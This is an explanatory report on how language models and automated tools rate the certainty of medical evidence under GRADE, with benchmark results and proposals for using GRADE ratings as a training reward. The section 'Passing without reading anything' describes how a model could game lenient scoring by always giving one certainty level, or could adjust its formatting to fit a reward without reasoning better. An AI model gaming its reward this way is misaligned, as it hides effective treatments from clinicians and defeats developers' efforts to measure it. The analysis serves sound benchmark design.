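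Outdated evidence can also make an answer too cautious. In one open-condition run, an agent found a 2020 Cochrane review whose record stated that newer reviews now covered the question. The agent didn't look for them and reported low certainty. The current review reports high certainty that there is no difference.

An agent that has to work from individual papers may instead be overconfident about their findings if it relies on abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered only one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

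### Whether "little or no difference" needs a qualifier

Across both conditions, 202 answers were worded too strongly, and 92 of these stated without qualification that a treatment made little or no difference. Gumus leaves open whether those 92 should lose the point.

Under the standard GRADE wording, a summary should hedge a finding of no difference unless the evidence is of high certainty, because certainty is often low when trials were too small to rule out an important effect. Review teams use the wording this way in practice. For example, the systematic review *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* reproduces the rule in its methods. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes software that writes systematic reviews, lists unhedged claims of no difference among the overclaims the software should flag. Its example is the statement "no difference in mortality was found",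 based on two trials with 200 people in total.

"Little or no difference" is an overstatement, because a doctor could stop a useful treatment because of it. It does sound cautious, though, and some readers may take it to mean only that the trials didn't find a difference. The instructions also offered the agents this exact phrase as a possible bottom line, which is a good reason not to treat all 92 answers as evidence of a tendency in the models.

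If Gumus excused all 92 answers, 192 wording failures would remain, including 110 that are too strong and 55 that are too weak. Overstatements would still outnumber understatements, but by two to one instead of almost four to one.

### What LLM judges and doctors have checked

A second LLM judge, from a different model family, agreed with the first on 94% of decisions in the open condition. Submitted answers lost the point for certainty wording at similar rates, 26.3% under the first judge and 27.7% under the second. But in a set of 169 answers, the second judge applied the penalty for irrelevant sources to 43% and the first to 1%, and this difference changed which agents Gumus could rank.

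So the finding on wording holds with either of these two judges. But models can misread something in the same way, and no doctor has graded any of the answers yet. AI coders also decided whether the wording in each error was too strong or too weak, using only the answer's opening statement of the effect.

Gumus drafted the scoring criteria, and doctors are now reviewing them, including the question of "little or no difference". Doctors will then grade 52 answers without knowing which agent wrote them or how the judges scored them. Gumus selected the answers and fixed the analysis in advance, so the sample can't be chosen afterwards to make the results look better. If only one doctor takes part, the kappa will be imprecise, with an expected margin of 0.10 to 0.14 on either side.

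Gumus didn't test frontier models, the most capable ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results can't show how often those models would make the same error. Other researchers have tested commercial models for overstatement, but with different tasks and measures.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a broader claim than its source:

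- It drops the limits on who or what a result applies to. One abstract reported that patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. The summary concluded that enoxaparin "is more effective".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. "Did not result in" extra heartbeats, in a study of coffee, became "does not significantly increase" them.
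- It turns a finding into advice. An abstract stated that the results supported using the Mediterranean diet in people with heart disease, and the summary suggested that such patients should consider it.

The table gives the number of texts with at least one broad claim, for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained such a claim.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
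|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy usually made broad claims more likely. Across the models tested with more than one prompt, it almost doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but didn't test this explanation.

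Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad claims about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in how often common events occur. On the medical abstracts, for example, LLaMA 3.3 made broad claims about four or five times as often as the originals, but its odds ratio was 39.

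A broad claim isn't necessarily an overstatement in GRADE's sense. The standard sentence "drug A probably reduces hospital admissions" is in the present tense and doesn't limit the claim to the people in the trials, so Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as broad. It is correct as a summary of a review with moderate-certainty evidence but goes too far as a summary of one trial, which seldom justifies a general conclusion. Many of the broad claims also contained a "may" or a "suggests". The study is therefore good evidence that these models drop the limits on a result, but it doesn't measure how often they drop a qualifier about certainty.

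### Tests of newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty directly. They asked models to rewrite single sentences and had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but the rewrite gave it as the explanation.

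Their results for the largest model tested from each of three companies were:

| Model | Research finding rewritten as news: more certain | Less certain | Radiology sentence paraphrased: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models made radiology sentences more certain more often than less certain, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite for news. Newer commercial models therefore still change the certainty of what they rewrite, but not all in the same direction. The percentages are not error rates for ordinary medical use, because news style encourages bolder claims and Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences for containing a word such as "suggests".

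People also find these comparisons difficult. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to judge which of two sentences was more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The LLM judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical participant did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person. Many individual judgements are still open to dispute.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested AI in a way closer to how clinicians use it. They turned 59 statements from four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy into short case descriptions and asked GPT-5.2 how to manage each patient. Three experts judged that the advice matched the guideline in 54 cases (92%), but that its tone matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence in only 44 (75%).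 The tone was right in 8 of the 18 cases with low-quality evidence.

This is the same pattern that Gumus found, now in a much stronger model. But Maida and colleagues scored the recommendation and the evidence together. If an answer said a doctor "should" do something that the guideline only suggested, they counted it as a fault even if the answer described the evidence correctly. They acknowledge that their scores can't separate the two kinds of mistake. They also collected only one answer to each question.

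The remedies these teams tested had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero because this greatly reduced broad claims in their tests. When Belem and colleagues did the same with newer models, certainty changed more often, mostly upwards. The two teams measured different things, but the setting isn't a dependable safeguard.

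Instructions that mention certainty have worked better than general requests for accuracy. Maida and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and to adjust its wording to fit, and the tone was right in 56 of 59 cases. Belem and colleagues had less success when they added an instruction to preserve certainty to two others, which were to keep the meaning and not to invent content. With all three instructions, models raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of rewritten sentences. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Maida and colleagues' experts looked mainly for wording that was too assertive, whereas Belem and colleagues counted changes in both directions. An instruction that made a model more cautious everywhere would do well on the first measure even if the wording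 matched the evidence no better.

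## Software and language models that rate certainty

Most of the agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* repeated the certainty rating in a Cochrane review, which is much easier than rating evidence that nobody has rated yet. Review teams would welcome help with the harder task. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which professional reviewers took a median of 30 minutes to rate a single outcome.

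Programs that rate certainty with little or no human help have matched human ratings about two-thirds of the time. One system matched them 86% of the time when experts settled its doubtful cases.

### Rating one domain at a time

Most of these programs follow the same steps as human reviewers, checking each domain (GRADE's term for a reason to rate down, such as imprecision) and subtracting levels of certainty. Some domains require only arithmetic. Once someone has chosen a threshold, software can easily check whether a confidence interval crosses it. Indirectness is harder, because no number shows whether the patients in a trial are similar enough to the patients the question is about.

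*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, an open-source program that applies an adapted version of GRADE to reviews of randomised trials. The researchers ran it on 115 Cochrane reviews and compared its output with human ratings:

| What URSE assessed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the review's own methods | 98% |
| Number of participants (for imprecision) | 97% |
| Heterogeneity, measured by I² | 90% |
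| Risk of bias | 73% |
| Overall certainty | 63% |

URSE did best on questions that are easier than those in GRADE. It judged imprecision by the number of participants, whereas in GRADE imprecision depends mainly on where the confidence interval lies. It judged inconsistency by I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. The quality of the review isn't a GRADE domain, since a careful review can find very weak evidence. Assessing risk of bias depends most on judging how researchers ran their trials, and URSE got it wrong about a quarter of the time.

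The overall agreement of 63.2% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44 after correction for chance. Working the formula backwards shows how much agreement chance alone would produce:

0.44 = (0.632 − chance) / (1 − chance), so chance ≈ 0.34

URSE therefore covered 44% of the distance between chance agreement (34%) and perfect agreement (100%). Correcting for chance matters because a program can agree with people fairly often without assessing the evidence. In a large set of Cochrane ratings that Šuster and colleagues collected, 34% were "low", so a program that rated everything "low" would match 34% of them but have a kappa of 0.

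Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. If the reviewers chose "high", an answer of "moderate" counts as much against a program as "very low", so URSE's kappa of 0.44 doesn't show how far its ratings were from the reviewers' when they differed. The experienced reviewers who rated the bronchiolitis evidence for Hartling and colleagues also had a kappa of 0.44, but they rated different evidence. URSE's developers don't recommend full automation, because GRADE depends on judgement and context. They suggest using the program alongside human raters.

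### Neural models trained on Cochrane ratings

In 2023, Šuster and colleagues used a neural network, EvidenceGRADEr, instead of written rules. They trained it on 13,440 ratings from the summary of findings tables of 2,252 Cochrane reviews. They took the reasons for each rating from the footnotes and discarded entries where those reasons didn't add up to the final rating. The network received figures such as the number of participants and the confidence interval, along with several passages from the review.

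The researchers scored it with F1. Here, precision is the share of the network's rating-down decisions that the reviewers had also made, and recall is the share of the reviewers' decisions that it found. The table compares the network with a trivial program that always names the two commonest reasons, risk of bias and imprecision:

| Reason for rating down | Trivial program | Network | Network without the review's text |
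|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imprecision | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Šuster and colleagues conclude that software can assess risk of bias and imprecision with reasonable accuracy. This seems generous, because reviewers rate down for these two reasons so often that the trivial program, which always names them, scores nearly as well. The network learned something about the rarer reasons, but it identified every reason correctly for only 29% of outcomes. Its F1 for the overall rating was 0.5 on GRADE's four levels and 0.74 when the researchers merged them into two (high or moderate, and low or very low).

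Some of that performance may have come from repeating the reviewers' rating. The text included the abstract, the authors' conclusions and the plain language summary, which reviewers write after rating the evidence and which often reveal the rating. Šuster and colleagues see the text as a source of details that the tables lack, and it may have both supplied those details and revealed the rating. But a team that wants help with its ratings hasn't written those passages yet, so the last column is the better guide to the network's usefulness. Without the text, the network did worse on risk of bias than the trivial program.

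### GRADErater and the Core GRADE instrument

The GRADE Working Group, which develops the system, is building an official tool called GRADErater. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles for the tool, including compliance with current guidance, transparency and human oversight. They wrote decision rules for every domain from official GRADE sources, had GRADE experts validate them, and used them to build a first version of the tool. This version covers ordinary meta-analyses and network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once.

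Sousa-Pinto and colleagues report no accuracy figures. They are still evaluating the rules and the user interface, and will seek the Working Group's formal approval only after revising both. Despite the paper's title, they list generative AI among the features they plan to add later. Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* programme lists the launch of the prototype alongside GRADEbot, a separate tool that helps people use GRADE.

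When software applies the rules, people may still have to make the judgements that the rules depend on. The earlier paper *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* used decision rules for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency in two network meta-analyses that researchers kept up to date. People had to give the software a risk-of-bias rating and an indirectness rating for every study. Two reviewers judged indirectness independently and then agreed on a rating. The software saved them from combining the judgements by hand and ensured that the same judgements always led to the same result.

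The group behind Core GRADE, the simplified version of the system, is developing its own AI instrument for reviews that compare two treatments. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists what a reviewer will have to specify or check, including:

- the original question and the source of the baseline risk;
- the threshold for rating certainty, and the minimal important difference for every outcome if that is the threshold;
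- the statistical model for pooling the results;
- how much of the evidence must come from high-risk studies before the rating drops;
- which subgroups to analyse, and which of them should show the larger effect.

These choices can change the rating. In the invented example of drug A, a smaller minimal important difference would probably have lowered the rating from low to very low. Trials of the drug can't show how large a reduction patients would care about, so choosing the threshold is a value judgement, even when a program does it.

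Guyatt wants the AI to justify each key decision so that a person can check it, and says this person will need a deep understanding of GRADE. If so, the instrument will save time for people who could have done the rating themselves, but will be much less helpful to a doctor without that training who wants to know how far to trust five new trials.

Guyatt considers no existing tool trustworthy, affordable and easy enough for widespread use, but some reviewers have already used language models. *Precision Medicine in Plant Food Allergy*, a published systematic review, used GPT-4 together with human raters to assess risk of bias and certainty, and describes this as a way to reduce human bias. Readers may find such claims hard to judge. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) examined published studies of these uses and found that they rarely had verifiable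 safeguards.

### GUIDE, with and without experts

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious system, which takes a clinical question from the literature search to a draft recommendation. At the rating step, AI agents apply GRADE to each outcome in parallel, and an expert decides when their ratings differ. The researchers used 12 questions from eye guidelines by NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England's health service. They gave the system NICE's own material for the rating step, so mistakes in earlier steps couldn't affect the ratings.

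| Agreement with NICE | With experts | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| Overall certainty | 86.1% | 68.8% |

With experts involved, agreement was about 90% on imprecision, indirectness and inconsistency, the other domains the researchers reported. On 20 more questions from four other specialties, agreement on overall certainty was 82.2%.

The agent's mistakes on risk of bias often came from details missing from a trial report. In a well-run trial, for example, nobody can find out which treatment the next patient will get, and researchers often ensure this by keeping the assignments in sealed envelopes. The agent tended to rate the risk as low if the report contained the word "sealed", even when the report didn't explain the procedure. The experts took the missing explanation as a sign of possible bias.

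The full system worked much better than one agent, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the experts because the researchers also removed the second agent. They also report percentages without kappa, so a program could have scored well by always answering "very low" if NICE had given most of these outcomes that rating. The NICE guidelines may also have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues tested six newer guidelines but didn't report agreement on certainty for them because GUIDE had found slightly different studies.

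GUIDE can also miss a mistake that both of its agents make, because it alerts an expert mainly when they disagree. This happened in the eye benchmark when the agents extracted data from the studies. All the remaining errors were missing numbers, and none had triggered an alert.

In a live test, two specialists used GUIDE to update NICE's advice on lenses for cataract surgery, while a separate group did the same work without AI. GUIDE's agents differed on only 6 of 291 GRADE judgements, all about indirectness, but this shows only that they were consistent with each other. GUIDE's ratings and reasons were also broadly similar to the human group's, which is more informative. Rating the evidence took that group eight hours, compared with about 25 minutes of the specialists' time with GUIDE. The test covered a single question, so it can't establish how accurate GUIDE is, but it is good evidence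 that such a system could save experts a lot of work.

### Tests on risk of bias

Several other teams have tested language models on risk of bias alone. Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, has 22 questions about a trial. A flowchart turns the answers into a proposed rating for each of five areas, such as randomisation or missing data, and the overall rating is normally the worst of the five.

The results have been poor. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models' ratings with human ratings. With the older version of the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. With RoB 2, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.13, and all four confidence intervals included zero, so the models may have done no better than chance.

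But people also disagree when they use RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ratings by ChatGPT-o3, the researchers' own panel and the reviewers who had originally assessed the trials. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The panel agreed with ChatGPT (median 0.33) about as well as it agreed with the original reviewers (0.28), while the median between ChatGPT and the original reviewers was 0.14.

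The two groups of people agreed well on randomisation (0.63), but ChatGPT agreed less with each group (0.43 and 0.26). *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found better results for an older model. It agreed with reviewers on randomisation about as well as people agree with each other, but its overall ratings fell clearly short of the best human figures of about 80%. People also disagreed when they used a different tool. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, human assessors using ROBUST-RCT had a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their ratings.

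In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having ten models answer the RoB 2 questions and rate the trial, then checking whether each model's ratings followed from its own answers. A model could therefore pass even if it was wrong about the trial.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always recognised which questions applied (98.9%). Its ratings of single areas followed from its answers 87.6% of the time, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. Huang and colleagues call this a catastrophic compounding of errors. Most of the inconsistency comes from one area, departures from the planned treatment, where the model's rating followed from its answers only 58% of the time. Multiplying the rates for all five areas gives 47%, close to the observed rate of full consistency across them, while multiplying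 the rates for the other four gives 81%. Some ratings that differ from the flowchart's may also be defensible, because the flowchart only proposes a rating.

A simple remedy for much of this problem is to have the model answer the questions and ordinary software apply the flowchart. Huang and colleagues found that enforcing the rules improved every model's accuracy, by between 2% and 24%. But rules can't correct a wrong answer about the trial. In a separate test with the older tool, models that had found the right passage still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases. GUIDE's agent made a similar mistake when it found the word "sealed" but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

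### Evidence grades in a model's internal states

All these studies judged models by their output. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, also examined what happens inside them. The idea was that a model's internal state might reflect how well the evidence supports a medical claim even if its answer to a direct question does not. The study used 22 open-weight models and 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Of these claims, 20,611 had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low.

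A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each of its layers. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the list for the last word of each claim and trained a linear estimator to predict the grade from it. For each grade, the estimator multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

score for a grade = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the language model's numbers. The estimator learns the weights (w) and the constant (b) from 14,425 claims labeled with their grades, then predicts the highest-scoring grade for each new claim. The language model doesn't change. If such a simple method works, the numbers contain information related to the grade, though the model may not use it.

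Tayebi Arasteh measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "low", for example, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen low-grade claim gets a higher "low" score than a randomly chosen claim with another grade. Suppose two low-grade claims score 0.7 and 0.4, and two claims with other grades score 0.5 and 0.2. The low-grade claim scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75 out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

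Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8, and all the models fell between 69.5 and 75.7. Tayebi Arasteh then asked the models to state the grade of each claim. The 16 that gave usable answers had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. The estimator's median accuracy was 47.1%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that clinical models contain information about the strength of evidence but don't express it in their answers.

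The accuracy comparison favours the estimator because it could learn from its training claims that "low" was the most common label, while the language models were not given this information. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were labelled "low", so a program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, more often than the typical estimator.

Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer comparison, because a program can't improve it by always giving the most common answer. The median correlation was 0.34 for the estimator, −0.03 for the stated grades, and 0.08 when the models were first given eight examples. The estimator was therefore detecting something that the stated grades didn't reflect.

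### Why the signal was mostly wording

Tayebi Arasteh's controls show that the estimator mostly detected word choice. A simple classifier based only on the words and letter sequences in a claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the estimator reached for any of the 22 models. Adding the internal states to this classifier made it worse for every model. After adjustment for wording, the estimator's correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and wasn't significant for any model.

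The estimator scored about 11 points higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, its hedging words and how common its words were, so it was picking up more than those features. But the labels came from three grading systems, and when Tayebi Arasteh trained the estimator on two of them and tested it on the third, the AUROC was 52.0, close to guessing. An estimator that had learned to recognise strong evidence should have kept some of its accuracy on the third system.

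Scores for new medical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were for topics whose claims came from a single source, so the estimator could do well by recognising that source's style.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best estimator, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning gave the worst. This also suggests that the estimator does not rely on an understanding of medical evidence, because larger models would be expected to do better if it did. Pushing a model's internal state in the direction associated with stronger evidence changed its stated certainty no more than pushing it in a random direction.

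Tayebi Arasteh still sees the signal as useful for flagging weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The estimator had a median AUROC of 69.2 and a median accuracy of 70.6% on this task. But 73% of the test claims had a low or very low grade, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate.

### What the labels measured

The problem with the labels is more serious than the controls show, because none of them are GRADE ratings. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) came from Trialstreamer, a database in which software estimates each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and labelled the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

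Unlike GRADE ratings, these labels describe a single trial instead of all the evidence on an outcome, and they do not reflect imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias. They are also relative, so a quarter of the trials would have been labelled "very low" even if all of them had been excellent. Because software produced the estimates, the study partly tests whether one program can predict another's output.

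The "high" labels are no better. 395 of the 513 claims with that label concern medical practices that a later trial overturned. Tayebi Arasteh labelled them "high" because doctors had once accepted the practice, but the text of the claim often describes the trial that discredited it. For example, one claim correctly reports a trial's finding that lockable boxes for storing pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, and ends by calling this a reversal, yet it is labelled false with high-grade evidence. These claims are typically 130 words long, compared with 22 for a Trialstreamer claim, so an estimator could tell them apart by length alone.

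The remaining labels came from two US panels on preventive care, and some of them reflect a panel's advice rather than its certainty in the evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a service a D when it recommends against it. Tayebi Arasteh converted every D to "very low", although a panel can have good evidence that a service doesn't help.

These labels also undermine the finding that the models' stated grades were at chance. One claim labelled "very low" reads, in full, "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". It omits how many samples the researchers tested, how they assigned them and whether other studies agree. A GRADE expert couldn't rate the certainty of the evidence from that sentence either, so a model's failure to do so isn't evidence that it represents the correct grade internally but doesn't output it.

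## GRADE as a target for training and testing AI

Language models still make many mistakes when they rate evidence. Developers could train them to do better by using ratings that human reviewers have published. For each outcome, developers would reward the model for stating the reviewers' certainty level, giving the reviewers' reasons for it, and describing the effect in words that match that level. They could use the same three checks to test a finished model.

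### How the reward would work

Developers would probably use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the question is about the invented drug A, where certainty is low because of risk of bias and imprecision. The level, the reasons and the wording earn one point each:

- "Low certainty, because of risk of bias and imprecision. Drug A may reduce admissions" scores 3.
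- "Low certainty, because of risk of bias and imprecision. Drug A reduces admissions" scores 2.
- "High certainty. Drug A reduces admissions" scores 0.

The average is 1.67, so training would favour the first answer and, slightly, the second, which overstates the effect. Training would discourage the second answer only once the model had improved enough to raise the average above 2.

The wording check is the most promising part of the idea because it doesn't need expert ratings. Software can compare the model's sentence with the certainty level the model has just stated and catch mismatches such as "low certainty" next to "reduces", the most common kind of error in *EvidenceAgentBench*. It can't catch a wrong level when the wording matches it, as when a model wrongly states "high certainty" and then writes "reduces".

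### Certainty of evidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are correct about as often as its confidence implies, for example about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. GRADE certainty is instead about the studies and doesn't depend on who is reading them.

A model that has read the review of drug A might correctly conclude, with 98% confidence, that the evidence is of low certainty. If it mistook its own confidence for the certainty of the evidence, it might write "drug A reduces admissions" because it was confident in its reading of the review. Training for calibration alone wouldn't prevent this, because that rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy, not for telling readers how good the trials were.

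The literature often uses "calibration" for both kinds of uncertainty. In the following two examples, it refers to the evidence. Gumus describes a missing "may" as a failure in "calibration of language", and *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a criterion called "uncertainty calibration" for whether a model's answer states the limits of what it retrieved. Neither kind of uncertainty gets much attention. A systematic review that Gumus cites found that only 1.2% of studies of language models in health care assessed calibration or uncertainty.

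Certainty also differs from truth, because a treatment with low-certainty evidence may turn out to work. So developers can't check a certainty rating by waiting to see whether the treatment works. To keep certainty and truth apart, Tayebi Arasteh used practices that later trials overturned.

### Three arguments for using GRADE

One argument for using GRADE as a target is that its criteria are public, so a developer can turn them into scoring rules. Gumus did this with a script that filled in a template for each of 65 questions, producing 745 criteria. But even simple rules can go wrong. When Gumus gave the judge empty answers, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer on 14 of the first 30 questions, and Gumus had to reword the rule. GRADE's criteria also leave some choices to the rater, so a script can't determine every rating.

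Another argument for GRADE is that experts have already produced many ratings. Šuster and colleagues collected 13,440 from Cochrane reviews, more than the 10,521 questions on which Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Med-R³*. Developers already use Cochrane's conclusions in a similar way. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) turned them into multiple-choice questions, keeping the newest 1,000 for testing and the 500 before those for validation. But those questions ask for the review's main conclusion, not a certainty rating with reasons.

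There are enough existing reviews for training, but a fair test needs new ones, which are published slowly. Gumus found 85 Cochrane records published between July and late October 2026, but only 50 yielded a usable question. Of the others, 13 were protocols for unfinished reviews, and 10 reported only surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes that matter to patients.

The argument for GRADE with the least evidence is that clinicians already know it. Doctors will have seen its labels in guidelines, but neither the survey on GRADE's standard wording nor the trials in Norway and the United States showed that busy doctors read "may" and "probably" as different levels of certainty.

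### Passing without reading anything

A careless scoring rule can reward a model that has learned nothing. Of the 65 questions in *EvidenceAgentBench*, 64 have a GRADE level: 12 high, 23 moderate, 20 low and 9 very low. The criterion for the level accepts the reviewers' rating or one level either side. A program that always answered "moderate" would therefore pass on every question rated high, moderate or low:

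12 + 23 + 20 = 55 of 64 (86%)

The table compares the four possible fixed answers under this rule and under one that requires the exact level:

| Answer to every question | Passes, one level either way | Passes, exact level |
|---|---|---|
| High | 35 (55%) | 12 (19%) |
| Moderate | 55 (86%) | 23 (36%) |
| Low | 52 (81%) | 20 (31%) |
| Very low | 29 (45%) | 9 (14%) |

The four agents that Gumus tested passed this criterion in 96% to 98% of runs. Those rates cover only about 70% to 85% of the gap between the best score possible from giving the same answer every time and a full score.

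The benchmark's penalty for overclaiming helps, but it changes which fixed answer pays best. The level is worth 2 points and the matching wording 1, and a rating more than one level too high costs 3. If the program always used the wording that goes with its fixed level, it would earn:

- always "moderate": 55 × 2 + 23 × 1 − 9 × 3 = 106 points of a possible 192;
- always "low": 52 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 124 points of 192.

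A rating of "low" is never more than one level too high, so it never incurs the penalty. A model trained on these rules could learn to rate everything as low-certainty, which would be safer than calling everything proven but would hide the treatments that work.

Lenient scoring also removes the training signal a model needs to improve. Lu and colleagues had their models write 16 answers to each question. If all 16 rated the certainty as "moderate" and passed, none would score above the average, and the model would learn nothing about certainty from that question.

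When Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 models to grade medical claims, six gave unusable answers, in some cases because they chose the same grade almost every time. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a systematic review, warns more generally that an incomplete reward can lead a model to adjust its formatting to meet the reward's rules without reasoning any better.

Balancing the questions wouldn't solve the problem, because always answering "moderate" would still pass 75% of the time under the lenient rule. Exact matching is much harder to exploit, but it gives no credit for a reasonable difference of one level. Giving half credit for answers one level out would be a compromise. On the unbalanced questions, it would lower the score for always answering "moderate" to 61% and for always answering "low" to 56%. Whatever the rule, developers should report the best fixed answer's score next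 to the model's.

### Objections to GRADE as a target

Ratings are partly judgements, so a model trained on them may learn one group's habits along with its skill. One remedy is to have a second team rate each outcome independently and to accept either team's rating. At about 30 minutes per outcome, this would take around 33 hours for a test of 65 outcomes and about 6,700 hours for all 13,440 ratings in the collection by Šuster and colleagues. That is realistic for a test but a lot of work for a training set.

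GRADE also doesn't apply to many of the questions clinicians ask. One question in *FaithMed* is which metal has built up in a patient with psychiatric symptoms, abnormal movements and rings around the corneas. The answer is copper, which involves no treatment effect to rate. Other questions require calculating a dose or a risk score. Developers could reward certainty ratings only on questions about treatment effects, but they would also have to check that the model didn't start adding ratings such as "moderate certainty" to calculations.

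A more serious difficulty is that many treatment questions have no rated review. These are the questions on which a clinician most needs help, but developers can't score a model's rating without a reviewers' rating to compare it with. They would have to hope that a model trained on rated questions would also rate the others well, and there is little evidence yet that it would. Gumus also notes that a review's rating can't always be rebuilt from the earlier literature. Rewarding a model for matching a rating it couldn't have worked out would teach it to guess, so developers should give it the trials the reviewers used, including details of how each trial was run.

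Even then, a model might learn to predict the label without appraising the evidence. It could associate certain review topics with "low", or a particular style of abstract with "very low". Asking for reasons helps only a little, since a program that always names risk of bias and imprecision is often right. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) faced a similar problem when it rewarded models for matching the American College of Radiology's published ratings of when a scan is appropriate. Because models can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, one version tied the reward for reasoning to the correct decision.

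A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) replaced the passages their models had retrieved with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points in a model trained to support its claims with sources, but by only 5 points in one trained just to get the answer right. The second model had evidently been answering mostly from memory. For GRADE, a tester could widen a confidence interval or remove the blinding from a trial report. A model that appraises the evidence should then lower its rating and give the change as the reason.

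### Training that has used evidence grades

Lu and colleagues put a grade for evidence into the reward itself, though not a GRADE rating. While their models were learning to search, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned each retrieved document a level from 1 to 6:

1. systematic reviews and meta-analyses
2. randomised trials
3. cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time
4. case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't
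5. case reports and case series
6. expert opinion

The reward for quality was 7 minus the evidence level, averaged across the studies found. A search that found a systematic review, a randomised trial and a case report would earn (6 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4.33. A separate reward encouraged the model to use what it had found.

The quality reward made a small difference. The table gives the average scores of a model with 7 billion parameters, trained with and without it:

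| | With quality reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests similar to the training questions | 62.78 | 61.37 |
| Other medical tests | 47.58 | 45.23 |
| All nine tests | 56.03 | 54.20 |

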